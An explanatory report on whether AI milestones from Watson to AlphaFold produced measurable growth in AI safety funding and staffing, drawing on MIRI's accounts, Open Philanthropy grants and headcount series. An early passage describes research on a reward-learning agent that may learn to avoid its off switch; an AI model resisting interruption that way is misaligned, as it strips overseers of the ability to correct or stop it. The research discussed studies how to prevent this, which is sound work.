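# AI capability milestones that produced no visible growth in AI safety work

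## AI safety work and the milestones of 2011 to 2021

AI safety work is paid work whose stated aim is to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It covers policy, strategy and technical research on AI systems. In 2011 two small institutes did nearly all of it. By 2021 the leading AI laboratories had their own safety teams, and university centres and independent organisations also did this work. Over the same ten years AI systems passed a series of capability milestones, meaning publicly dated results in which a system does something no system had done before.

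There is little evidence that some of the most celebrated AI advances of 2011 to 2021 brought more money or people into safety work. IBM's Watson won a television quiz in 2011, AlexNet changed image recognition in 2012, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar beat professional video-game players in 2018 and 2019, and AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins between 2018 and 2021. Safety spending did rise in some of those years, apparently for other reasons, so any claim that safety work did not grow also needs checking.

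### What counts as AI safety work

The worry behind AI safety work predates all of these systems. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that machines past a certain level of intelligence could repeatedly make themselves smarter until they far surpassed humans. He called this an "intelligence explosion". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe if such an event occurs. (The institute, known as MIRI, was called the Singularity Institute until early 2013.) Many people in the field also worry about slower routes to disaster, such as a system that pursues a goal its designers never intended, or one that a malicious user uses to cause harm.

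Capability work makes a system able to do more, such as win more games or label more photographs correctly. Safety researchers study whether people can keep the system under control and whether it will do what they meant. A 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute illustrates the difference. An agent that learns from rewards may also learn to avoid its off switch if being switched off reduces its reward. Orseau and Armstrong looked for a way to let an overseer interrupt such an agent repeatedly without the agent learning anything from the interruptions. Their method does not raise the agent's score.

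Safety work cannot always be clearly separated from capability work. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better, partly as a safety technique. Companies later used the same approach to make commercial chatbots more useful. Classifying work by its stated aim at the time settles most such cases, but not all.

Sources also define AI safety differently. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* defines the field very broadly, as reducing risks from AI. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) counts only organisations that explicitly work to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. It excludes computer scientists who study verification or auditing for other reasons, and people who work on near-term AI policy. The definition used here also excludes ordinary product safety and general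 AI ethics, unless a source includes them in its figures.

### Who did the work, and who paid for it

In August 2011, the Singularity Institute in California described itself as the only organisation dedicated to mitigating catastrophic risks from AI. The claim was self-interested but fair, since the institute at Oxford studied many other subjects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, had founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. Besides doing research, it ran an annual conference for about 1,000 people, a large online forum called LessWrong, and training courses in clear thinking, according to its *Strategic Plan* (2011). With another $500,000 in donations, it hoped to hire two more full-time researchers, run a two-week summer programme and offer some prizes.

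*SIAI* (2011), an outside reading of the institute's tax filings up to 2009, found that the investor Peter Thiel and several other large donors supplied most of its revenue. In 2007, three people gave $323,000 between them. Few well-known experts endorsed the institute. In an exchange in the files of Open Philanthropy (2011), which later became the field's largest funder, a sceptical questioner told the institute that the more famous people who ought to know better mostly seemed to ignore its arguments, and that the questioner's acquaintances who seemed best placed to judge those arguments mostly disagreed with them. The institute answered that its two biggest endorsers were probably Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

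The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, with money from the technology writer James Martin. In its early years it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and much of their work was on the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, traces the institute's turn towards AI to a book that Bostrom began in 2009, in which the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. Sandberg was a long-serving member of FHI and admits that his account is not unbiased. FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011 and hired technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

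By 2016, AI Impacts counted over 50 organisations with explicit safety programmes. As late as 2014, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had done almost all the field's work. Many of the new organisations were small academic projects funded by a $10 million grant programme run by the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit. FHI reported that Elon Musk had agreed to fund the programme after a conference in early 2015. Larger university centres were also starting up, including Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. FHI had about 24 people, counting associates and support staff, and its *Annual Review 2016* describes weekly meetings with DeepMind researchers.

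The first industry teams were tiny. AI Impacts estimated that DeepMind had three to four full-time equivalents at the end of the year, most of them new arrivals, and that OpenAI and Google Brain, Google's other AI research group, had between 0.5 and 1.5. These estimates came from conversations with researchers, and the companies did not confirm them. MIRI remained the largest research group, with seven research fellows. Several of the new industry staff had come from FHI, MIRI and similar places, so spending rose by more than the amount of work did. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving and funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and soon became the field's largest donor.

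**2021.** The field now had its own specialist firms and grantmakers. Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which builds large AI models and studies their safety. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI at about the same time, started the Alignment Research Center. Redwood Research, a non-profit that tests safety ideas on working models, grew quickly. DeepMind and OpenAI both had established safety teams, although OpenAI's had lost senior people to the new organizations. Open Philanthropy was still making large grants, and Timelines Wiki estimates that Jaan Tallinn gave $15–20 million that year, much of it for AI safety.

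The older institutes had a harder time. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising starting in 2020. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 and became independent, which Sandberg attributes to bureaucratic restrictions. MIRI was winding down a line of research it had found disappointing. Much of the apparent expansion in 2021 was therefore people changing employers, and a new organisation is weak evidence of growth without knowing where its staff came from.

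### The technical terms

Machine learning is the practice of building programs that find patterns in data, unlike older programs, which follow rules a programmer wrote. A neural network is one such program, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers arranged in layers. During training, an algorithm changes those numbers little by little to bring the output closer to the right answer. Deep learning is machine learning that uses networks with many layers.

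Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The program takes an action and receives a numerical reward or penalty, and the algorithm then makes better-rewarded actions more likely. It suits games because the score serves as the reward and a program can play against copies of itself for as long as the computing budget allows.

The milestones used different techniques. AlexNet was a neural network that learned from labelled photographs, and AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had already measured. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar combined neural networks with reinforcement learning. Watson, built in an earlier style, ran many separate language-analysis programs in parallel and used machine learning chiefly to weigh their candidate answers. Most of the progress after 2012 came through deep learning, but MIRI's research agenda placed little emphasis on it, according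 to AI Impacts' 2014 account. A striking neural network result therefore did not automatically give MIRI, the main safety group of the time, a new problem to work on.

### The milestones in order

- **February 2011:** IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*.
- **Autumn 2012:** AlexNet, from the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet contest in image recognition by a wide margin.
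- **March 2016:** DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one.
- **December 2018:** DeepMind's AlphaFold came first in CASP, a contest held every two years in which entrants predict the shapes of proteins.
- **January 2019:** DeepMind showed recordings from the previous month of AlphaStar beating two professionals at the strategy game *StarCraft II*.
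- **April 2019:** OpenAI Five, which had lost to professional teams in August 2018, beat the reigning world champions at the team game *Dota 2*.
- **May 2020:** OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many written tasks after seeing only a few examples.
- **November 2020:** A second version of AlphaFold predicted many of the CASP proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could.
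- **July 2021:** DeepMind released AlphaFold's code and a public database of its predictions.

The list includes AlphaGo and GPT-3 for comparison. People usually credit them, along with ChatGPT (November 2022), with drawing new people and money into AI safety.

### Why anyone would expect a response

The case for expecting one is about time. If the danger comes from very capable systems, then a result that arrives earlier than people thought means they have less time to prepare. Concern ought to rise, and resources ought to follow concern. For that to happen, four things have to occur in sequence:

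1. People notice the milestone. Donors, students and AI researchers matter here at least as much as the general public.
2. They revise their expectations, and come to think that powerful AI is nearer or more dangerous than they had supposed.
3. They decide to act, by giving money, changing career or starting an organisation.
4. Money and staff become available, which takes an employer with a vacancy, a budget to pay for it and a problem that a new recruit can work on.

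If any step between a milestone and new safety work fails, budgets and headcounts can stay where they were. A delay can look much like a failure, because donated money takes time to turn into work. AI Impacts assumed that the researchers who won Future of Life Institute grants in 2015 spent nothing that year, 37% of the money in 2016 and the rest later.

The chain also depends on an audience that still had something to learn. The people who paid for safety work in 2011 already believed that machines would eventually surpass human intelligence, and the Singularity Institute wrote in its plan that machines surpass human ability in new domains every year. They roughly expected another such result. A milestone could still have moved them to give more, but a large response would have needed to come mostly from people outside the field.

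The proposed explanations for the lack of response differ on which step failed. One is that the public or specialists paid too little attention to notice the result. Another is that the result was not novel enough, so people saw it but learned little from it, as with one more game victory after several others. A third is that people understood the result but did not decide to act because of the kind of task involved. For example, someone may accept that AlphaFold was a great advance and see it only as good news for medicine.

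Explanations based on timing concern the last step, from wanting to work on AI safety to doing it. A viewer who watched Watson win in February 2011 and wanted to work on AI safety had two small institutes to apply to, and might have found it hard to learn what the work involved. At the end of that year, the Singularity Institute's appeal for donations still listed a document of open research problems among the things to be published (Louie 2011).

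## What counts as no visible growth, and what the records show

People who say that a milestone brought no growth in AI safety work may mean any of three things:

- Nothing rose. Money and staff fell, stayed level or grew no faster than they usually did.
- Something rose, but for a known reason that had nothing to do with the milestone.
- Something rose, and nobody has established why.

Only the first of these is a true absence of growth. When spending rises for a known reason other than the milestone, there is growth, but it isn't attributed to the milestone. When the rise is unexplained, the milestone may have contributed even though no donor or founder said so.

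Growth is visible only if it stands out from a record's ordinary ups and downs, so these have to be measured first. The window for a response is the milestone's calendar year and the two after it, which gives donors time to give and organisations time to hire. Windows this long can overlap: those for Watson and AlexNet share 2012 and 2013, and GPT-3 appeared in the middle of the windows for AlphaStar and AlphaFold. A rise in a shared year does not by itself show which milestone prompted it.

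### MIRI's accounts

The longest continuous record comes from MIRI. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* reproduces figures from the institute's Form 990, the return that most American charities must file each year. The figures include expenses and contributions, which are the gifts and grants the institute received.

| Year | Contributions | Change | Expenses | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
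| 2010 | $756,002 | | $644,669 | |
| 2011 | $664,211 | −12% | $955,744 | +48% |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | +51% | $1,314,099 | +37% |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | +32% | $702,093 | −47% |
| 2014 | $1,237,556 | −7% | $947,787 | +35% |
| 2015 | $1,584,114 | +28% | $1,652,563 | +74% |
| 2016 | $2,277,661 | +44% | $1,764,736 | +7% |
| 2017 | $5,846,451 | +157% | $2,123,167 | +20% |
| 2018 | $5,518,515 | −6% | $3,660,550 | +72% |
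| 2019 | $4,548,281 | −18% | $6,050,067 | +65% |
| 2020 | $7,629,217 | +68% | $7,715,556 | +28% |
| 2021 | $25,771,321 | +238% | $6,805,494 | −12% |

Contributions and expenses often move in opposite directions. Contributions are more likely to show a quick reaction, since a donor who watched Watson win in February 2011 could have sent a cheque in March. Expenses are more closely tied to the work, but they also reflect decisions about money received earlier.

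In 2011, the year of Watson, contributions to MIRI fell by 12% and its expenses rose by 48%. About nine-tenths of the extra $311,000 of spending was covered by the change from a surplus of $270,229 in 2010 to a deficit of $9,388 in 2011. Most of the rest came from programme income (fees the institute earned from its own activities), which rose from $158,891 to $282,134 and more than made up for the fall in gifts. The extra money did not come from new donors, so the rise in expenses does not show that the field responded.

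The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2018 and 2019. MIRI's expenses rose by 72% and then 65%, while contributions fell in both years. It had roughly doubled its staff, which it could afford because gifts in 2017 had helped raise its net assets from $3.1 million to $7.6 million in a single year. MIRI had this money before OpenAI Five, AlphaStar or AlphaFold had competed in public against the world's best.

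Total revenue would be a worse guide than either column. It rose by 73% in 2012, but $332,324 of that year's revenue came from selling assets, and another $365,806 came the same way in 2013. Programme income fell from $295,086 to $1,203 in 2013, probably because the institute had given up its annual conference. The end of the conference may also account for much of the 47% drop in expenses that year, so the drop is not good evidence that interest in AI safety fell just after AlexNet.

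### How large a response would have shown up

MIRI's contributions varied a lot even in quiet years. The six yearly changes from 2010 to 2016 give a rough measure of this normal variation, which is needed to judge whether a rise is unusual.

Log changes are the easiest to work with. A log change is the natural logarithm of the ratio of one year's figure to the previous year's. On this scale, a doubling and a halving are the same size with opposite signs, and yearly changes can be added to get the change over several years.

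| Year | Ratio to previous year | Log change |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.879 | −0.129 |
| 2012 | 1.515 | 0.415 |
| 2013 | 1.321 | 0.279 |
| 2014 | 0.931 | −0.072 |
| 2015 | 1.280 | 0.247 |
| 2016 | 1.438 | 0.363 |

The six changes add up to 1.103, so the average is 1.103 ÷ 6 = 0.184, or growth of about 20% a year. The standard deviation measures how far a typical year differs from that average. The squared differences add up to 0.262. Dividing by five (one fewer than the number of observations) gives 0.0524, and the square root of that, 0.229, is the standard deviation.

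A common rule of thumb treats a value as unusual if it lies more than two standard deviations from the average:

0.184 + 2 × 0.229 = 0.642

Converting back from logarithms, e^0.642 = 1.90. Contributions would therefore have had to rise by about 90% in one year to stand out.

In 2011 that would have meant contributions of about $1.44 million. An average year would have brought in roughly $909,000, so Watson would have needed to attract about $527,000 in extra gifts for its effect to be distinguishable from an ordinary good year. Even if Watson had led donors to give the full $500,000 that the institute's plan asked for that August, the total would have fallen just short of $1.44 million.

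The test could have missed an effect of that size, but the fall in contributions narrows the range of possible effects. If 2011 would have been a very bad year without Watson, two standard deviations below the average, contributions would have dropped by 24%, to about $575,000. They were actually $664,211, so even under that assumption Watson brought MIRI about $90,000. For the effect to be larger, the year without Watson would have to have been more than two standard deviations below the average.

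The test is weaker over a whole window. If the yearly changes are independent, contributions would have had to almost quadruple between 2010 and 2013 to stand out. They grew by 76%, very close to the average pace for the period. Growth was similar in the AlexNet window, at 86% between 2011 and 2014.

The 90% threshold is crude because it rests on only six observations. A stricter calculation, which allows for uncertainty about both the average and the spread, raises it to about 127%. Using all eleven changes up to 2021 raises it to roughly 240%, about the size of the 2021 rise itself. The test is also somewhat circular, because the years being tested help set the threshold. If AlexNet did bring in donors in 2012, their gifts made the spread look wider. Leaving 2012 out lowers the threshold to 79%, which is still above the actual rise of 51%. The contest result also came in the autumn, when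 most of that year had already passed.

Only two years pass the 90% threshold. One is 2017, which followed AlphaGo and falls outside the windows of the milestones that supposedly had no effect. The other is 2021, when two cryptocurrency donors together gave about $19.6 million. Without their gifts, contributions would have been about $6.2 million, 19% less than in 2020.

Expenses are even noisier. The same calculation for 2010 to 2016 gives a threshold of about 174%, largely because of the sharp drop in 2013. This seems too strict, since it excludes the rises of 2018 and 2019. Spending nearly tripled between 2017 and 2019, the largest two-year rise in the table, and the institute had taken on many new people. It is more sensible to accept that safety work at MIRI grew in those years because of money it already had.

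### Spending across the field

MIRI became less representative of the field over time. AI Impacts estimated that the field spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. MIRI's expenses were 54%, 50% and 27% of those totals. A fall in its contributions in 2011 is therefore fairly good evidence about the whole field, but a fall in 2019 is much weaker evidence.

The field totals nearly doubled in 2015 and doubled again in 2016. There are no earlier figures to show whether that pace was unusual. AI Impacts attributes most of the 2015 increase to MIRI and the first industry researchers. MIRI's tax filings support this. Its expenses rose by about $705,000 that year, a little under half of the field's $1.53 million increase. For 2016, AI Impacts points to the Future of Life Institute's grants and more industry spending, especially at DeepMind.

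These known causes are only the immediate ones. Knowing that a grant programme raised spending does not explain why someone set up the programme. A capability milestone could have contributed to that decision, but only evidence about the donor's reasons would show it.

The totals have some weaknesses of their own:

- The industry figures are rough. AI Impacts multiplied its headcount estimates by about $300,000 a person, to cover salary, overheads and computing.
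- Moves from non-profits to companies inflate the totals, since the same researcher could cost around ten times as much afterwards.
- Money often passed through several organisations, and AI Impacts warns that it may have counted some of it twice.
- The figure of $10.5 million for 2017 is a forecast made in February of that year, so the series of actual estimates ends in 2016.

The field totals are therefore most useful for 2015 and 2016. They help little with the milestones in question because they begin in the last year of the AlexNet window and stop two years before OpenAI Five played its first professional teams.

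### Open Philanthropy's grants

For the later milestones, the natural source is Open Philanthropy's published database of its grants. Its early giving on AI was small. It contributed $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant programme (Open Philanthropy, 2017). By September 2016 it had given around $7.5 million in total to work on AI risk, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*.

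This kind of giving is hard to date. In March 2017 the foundation recommended $30 million for OpenAI, to be paid at $10 million a year for three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017). Counting the whole grant in 2017 produces a jump that year and a drop in 2018, when OpenAI Five first appeared, while counting the payments gives $10 million in each of 2017, 2018 and 2019. Because the grant was general support for a laboratory that did both safety and capability work, some of it probably falls outside the definition of AI safety work used here.

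A similar problem affects 2019. The largest AI grant recommended that year was a five-year grant to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, but Open Philanthropy had already included it in its review of 2018. Depending on the method, the biggest grant of the period therefore falls either in the same year as AlphaFold's first win or in the year after. We can't infer much about cause from either date, because a foundation does not usually plan a new university centre in a few weeks.

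Annual totals do rise over the whole period. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* took 107 grants from the database, adjusted them for inflation and fitted a straight line to the yearly amounts from 2015 to 2021. The line rises by $9.34 million a year, with a standard error (a measure of the slope's uncertainty) of $4.88 million. The p-value is 0.114, meaning that with no underlying trend, chance would produce a slope at least this steep about 11% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%, so with only seven years of data, even growth that most people would call large is not statistically significant.

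The same results show how big a one-year response could have been without anyone noticing. For seven consecutive years, the squared distances from the middle year add up to 28. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of 28 gives the typical distance between a year's grants and the trend line:

4.88 × 5.29 = about $26 million

Two such distances come to about $52 million. Open Philanthropy could have reacted to AlphaStar by funding MIRI's entire budget several times over, and the yearly total would still have looked like normal variation. There may well have been no such reaction, but the annual totals vary too much to rule one out.

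Programmes that repeat every year avoid some of this unevenness. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, which supports doctoral students, lists $2.325 million for the class of 2019, $2.3 million for 2020 and $1 million for 2021. These amounts show no sign of a rise after the game victories or AlphaFold's first win. Class size may depend more on the applicants than on how worried the funder is, so this is only modest evidence.

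The foundation's own accounts also suggest continuity. Apart from the Georgetown grant, its highlights for 2019 were further support for MIRI and for Ought, a research non-profit, and a second class of fellows. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* again describes mostly renewals, along with some grants for research on adversarial robustness, which means making systems better at resisting inputs designed to mislead them.

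One smaller funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, did expect a sharp rise. It makes small grants, many of them to individuals, for work on AI risk and other long-term problems such as pandemics. In Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), its managers wrote that they had spent $1.4 million in 2020 and expected to be able to spend $3–8 million in 2021. They were still raising some of that money and had applied to another fund for $1–1.5 million. Not all of the increase was for AI safety, and the managers did not link it to any milestone, so it belongs with the rises whose cause nobody has established.

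These sources also overlap. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI, so the same grant can appear in both the foundation's total and MIRI's contributions. If both rise together, the increase may come from a single grant.

### Why headcounts cannot date a response

Counting people would avoid several of these problems. A headcount series compiled in 2025 has estimates for every year from 2010, including about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) working on technical AI safety in 2025. It shows slow growth until about 2020 and much faster growth afterwards, but this pattern alone may not settle which milestones mattered.

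It cannot do so because of how its compiler filled in the earlier years. He estimated each organisation's present staff from its website, research output and LinkedIn, then assumed it had had the same number every year since it was founded. He acknowledged the problem when readers raised it, and gave DeepMind as an example. DeepMind's estimated 30 safety researchers in 2025 also appear in the total for 2010, the year it was founded, although AI Impacts put the number at three or four even at the end of 2016.

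If DeepMind had hired ten safety researchers in 2019 because of AlphaStar, the series would show no change that year, since it already includes those ten people from 2010 onwards. The total rises only when a new organisation appears, and then by the number of people who work there today. A company that had two safety researchers when it was founded in 2021 and 40 in 2025 adds 40 to the 2021 figure. This method probably produces some of the apparent acceleration after 2020.

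An earlier version of the series, from 2022, assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew in a straight line to its current size, which is more realistic for most organisations but removes any sudden burst of hiring. The two versions differ a great deal for the same years. One reader noted that the 2016 estimate had risen from under 50 technical researchers to over 100. Another, who had been in the field in 2015, remembered at most 30 people where the newer version had about 50, and the compiler agreed that the newer figure was too high.

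### What none of the records include

Several kinds of response would not appear in any of these figures. Companies did not publish safety budgets, so an engineer at Google who moved to safety work after AlexNet would not be counted. University staff are also hard to see. The Future of Humanity Institute's technical hires in 2011 and 2012 were a real increase in such a small field, but they would not appear in MIRI's accounts. These hires fall in Watson's window, but the institute had begun turning towards AI before Watson won.

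Students are a bigger gap in the records. Someone who started a computer science degree in 2012 because of AlexNet, and took a first safety job in 2018, would appear in them four years after the window closed. Others may have changed their minds but not acted until a later event gave them a reason or an opportunity. Accounts and grant lists will not show these people, but a survey or a set of career histories might.

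### The verdict for each milestone

Probably nothing rose more than usual after Watson or AlexNet. The evidence is stronger for 2011, when contributions fell, than for 2012, when they rose by half. That increase could easily include a modest response to AlexNet.

MIRI's spending grew in 2018 and 2019, but for a reason that predated the milestones. Contributions in those two years provide no evidence of a reaction to the milestones. In 2020 and 2021 there was growth in several places at once, and the records explain only part of it. The two cryptocurrency gifts explain MIRI's very large 2021 total, but the records give no cause for the Long-Term Future Fund's expansion. New organisations also appeared in 2021, although many of their founders already worked in the field.

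The window for AlphaStar and OpenAI Five starts in 2019, when both had beaten top professionals. If it started in August 2018, when OpenAI Five lost its matches, it would cover the same years as the window for AlphaFold's first win.

| Milestone | Window | MIRI contributions, by year | MIRI expenses, by year | Other records | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson (February 2011) | 2011–2013 | −12%, +51%, +32% | +48%, +37%, −47% | A few technical hires at Oxford, after an earlier turn to AI | Nothing rose visibly |
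| AlexNet (autumn 2012) | 2012–2014 | +51%, +32%, −7% | +37%, −47%, +35% | Field spending of $1.75m in 2014, with no earlier figure | Nothing rose visibly, though a modest response could be hidden in 2012–2013 |
| AlphaFold, first version (December 2018) | 2018–2020 | −6%, −18%, +68% | +72%, +65%, +28% | Fellowship level in 2019–2020; Open Philanthropy's totals too uneven to judge | Expenses rose for another known reason |
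| AlphaStar and OpenAI Five (January and April 2019) | 2019–2021 | −18%, +68%, +238% | +65%, +28%, −12% | Fellowship down by more than half in 2021; Open Philanthropy's totals too uneven to judge | MIRI's figures rose for other known reasons; cause of wider growth in 2021 unknown |
| AlphaFold, second version and public release (November 2020 and July 2021) | 2020–2023, with figures to 2021 | +68%, +238% | +28%, −12% | Long-Term Future Fund expected to spend $3–8m in 2021, up from $1.4m | MIRI's contributions rose for another known reason; cause of wider growth unknown |

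## Watson in 2011 and the role of public attention

Watson probably had a larger television audience than any other milestone that produced no visible growth in AI safety work. If public attention were enough to bring money and people into the field, some growth would have been likely after the February 2011 broadcast. But gifts to the Singularity Institute fell that year, and nothing else in the records stands out.

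### The match and its audience

On *Jeopardy!*, the host reads clues and three contestants race to press a buzzer. A correct response adds the clue's value to the contestant's score, and a wrong one subtracts it. Watson played against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's most successful champions. The match consisted of two games, broadcast over three episodes on 14, 15 and 16 February, and the contestant with the highest combined winnings won.

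After the first episode, Watson and Rutter were tied at $5,000 and Jennings had $2,000, according to TV Insider's *On 'Jeopardy!' 15 Years Ago, IBM's Supercomputer Watson Beat Ken Jennings*. *Watson* (2011), by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, gives the final scores as $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter.

Watson's *Jeopardy!* match averaged a national rating of 7.9 over its three nights, according to Next TV's *Watson Wins 'Jeopardy!' and ratings*. That means an average of about nine million homes watched, or 7.9% of the roughly 116 million American homes with a television. On the last night only *American Idol* drew more households, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Jeopardy!' finds the right ratings answers with IBM's Watson and Ken Jennings* (2011). Brioux.tv's *Ratings across Canada Feb 14 to 20* (2011) estimates that the match drew over two million viewers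 a day in Canada.

Many of these people watched the show anyway. The American rating dropped to 6.5 the day after Watson left and to 5.7 the day after that. If 5.7 was the normal level, Watson added 2.2 points, or about 2.5 million homes. Next TV's *IBM's Watson* reports a rating of 9.1 in the cities where Nielsen measured audiences overnight, up from an average of 7.0 in February 2010. On either comparison, about a quarter of the audience came for the match.

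That audience was still huge compared with the size of the field. The Singularity Institute would have needed about $527,000 in extra gifts for 2011 to stand out from an ordinary good year, which is less than six cents for each home that tuned in. One home in ten thousand, giving about $575, would have been enough. A shortage of viewers therefore doesn't plausibly explain the missing response.

### How Watson chose an answer

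People's conclusions from the match depended partly on how they thought Watson worked. A team at IBM led by David Ferrucci spent nearly four years preparing the system and tested it in 55 practice rounds against former champions, according to Broadcasting & Cable's *Resistance Is Futile*. During the match, Watson received each clue as text and could not hear the other players. It had no internet connection, so it relied on documents the team had chosen in advance.

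For each clue, the system went through four steps in under three seconds:

1. Many search and language programs worked on the clue at the same time, using different strategies, and produced a list of candidate answers.
2. Other programs scored the evidence for each candidate, for example by checking how well a passage that mentioned it matched the wording of the clue.
3. A statistical model, which the team had trained on thousands of sample questions, combined the scores into a percentage that expressed confidence in each candidate.
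4. If the confidence in the top candidate was above a threshold, Watson pressed the buzzer.

A simple calculation shows why the threshold mattered. Suppose a clue is worth *v* dollars and the chance of being right is *p*. The average result of answering is:

*pv* − (1 − *p*)*v* = (2*p* − 1)*v*

This is positive only when *p* is above 50%. A good threshold also depends on the scores and what opponents are likely to do, but a player who buzzes on weak guesses will usually lose money.

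The New Atlantis (2011), an American magazine about technology and society, collected examples of how Watson's confidence determined whether it answered. One Jeopardy! clue described a literary villain who would be easier to catch "if you'd just name him". Watson's top candidate was Harry Potter, with 37% confidence, and the correct answer, Voldemort, came second with 20%. Answering at 37% confidence would have lost about a quarter of the clue's value on average, and Watson did not answer.

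With a higher confidence threshold, Watson answers fewer questions but gets a larger share of them right. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, IBM's team plotted this trade-off from 2007 to 2010 and compared it with the results of the best human players. The company decided Watson was ready once its performance came close enough to that of those players.

The threshold was no help in the final round of each game, in which every contestant has to answer. In the first game the category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue described a city whose two largest airports are named after a hero and a battle of the Second World War. Jennings and Rutter both wrote Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto, and the audience gasped. Millions of viewers saw the machine beat two champions and make a mistake that few adults would make.

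### How people read the result

Journalists' worries about Watson were mainly about jobs. On the second day of the match, Martin Ford (2011) warned in *Fortune*, in *Will IBM's Watson put your job in jeopardy?*, that similar software could compete for work in customer service, legal research and medical diagnosis. He thought that high unemployment might become normal. He also wrote that Watson was not a true thinking machine, and that human-like AI was at least decades away and perhaps impossible. Readers who accepted all of this might worry about the labour market, but they had very little reason to donate to the Singularity Institute.

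Other commentators thought the win showed less than it seemed to. A blogger had asked whether the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses our own, had just happened on *Jeopardy!*. The New Atlantis replied that the match was "one giant leap for robot publicity, but only a small step for robotkind". The magazine's writer argued that most clues contain specific keywords, so a search engine with some added language processing can find the answer. One reader objected that finding a page containing the answer is much easier than picking out the answer itself. The writer agreed that Watson was impressive, but still thought IBM had mostly applied existing methods to a task that suited them.

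Goertzel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both treated Watson's progress as good news. Goertzel had at first dismissed Watson as little more than an elaborate database lookup. After watching the match, he still thought this was technically accurate, but said he felt excitement and even some pride in his field. He expected Watson's technology to play some part in human-level AI one day. Kurzweil went further and saw in Watson a growing command of language, an ability that had set humans apart.

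A reader of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog asked him whether Watson had changed his mind about how near human-like AI was (Aaronson 2011). He answered that his best guess for the singularity had dropped from about 5,000 years away to about 4,000, and joked that he had made up both numbers. He predicted that people who expected a singularity would mostly find Watson trivial. He himself called the result impressive, and reported that a talk at MIT by one of Watson's developers was so full that he could not get into the room. Aaronson had paid close attention and changed his expectations a little, but the change gave him no reason to do anything.

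Some people who already followed the debate about AI risk could take Watson as mildly reassuring. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had argued that a few major insights might produce a sudden leap in AI, while Hanson expected gradual progress from many small improvements and a growing stock of knowledge. In 2010, before the match, one online commenter counted Watson as evidence for Hanson's view because it didn't depend on a single key insight. Ferrucci had said that a new algorithm used to improve performance by 10 or 15 percent, and that half a percent was now a good result. Gradual progress can still end in disaster, but it leaves more time to notice problems, so a better Watson did not necessarily give this commenter a reason for more urgency.

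### What the Singularity Institute was discussing that month

In February 2011 the institute spoke with GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose recommendations could bring in donors. GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky took notes, and Watson does not appear in them.

The institute's staff talked about two books on rationality that Yudkowsky was writing, their attempts to publish in academic journals, and a residential programme for visiting fellows that cost about $15,000 a month. They also described a plan for a panel of experts to make sense of the research on popular subjects such as diet. Peter Thiel gave $250,000 of the money they had raised over the previous year.

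Karnofsky once suggested that the institute could prove its abilities by inventing something useful and harmless, such as a speech recognition or translation program, both close to Watson's subject. The staff were reluctant because they thought publishing knowledge useful for building general AI could be dangerous.

The absence of Watson from the notes is only modest evidence, because the conversation may have taken place before the broadcast and edited notes can leave things out. But the producers had announced the match well in advance, and an organisation that saw it as a chance to win over sceptics would have had an obvious reason to mention it to Karnofsky, who was one. The institute was also not looking for new donors at the time. When Karnofsky asked whether substantially more money would lead to a substantial expansion, the staff said they had no immediate plans for more funding.

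### What makes an event change an agenda

Political scientists have studied for decades why some events push an issue onto the public agenda and others don't. The term "focusing event" comes from John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on American health and transport policy. Birkland (2019) explains in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that Kingdon used it for three things: a crisis or disaster, a symbol that suddenly catches on, and the personal experience of a policymaker.

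Thomas Birkland prefers a narrower definition. He calls an event a potential focusing event if it is rare, does harm or suggests future harm, affects a particular community, and becomes known to the public and to policymakers at the same time. He says "potential" because nobody can tell how much an event focused attention until its effects appear. In his work, he looks for those effects over the following two years.

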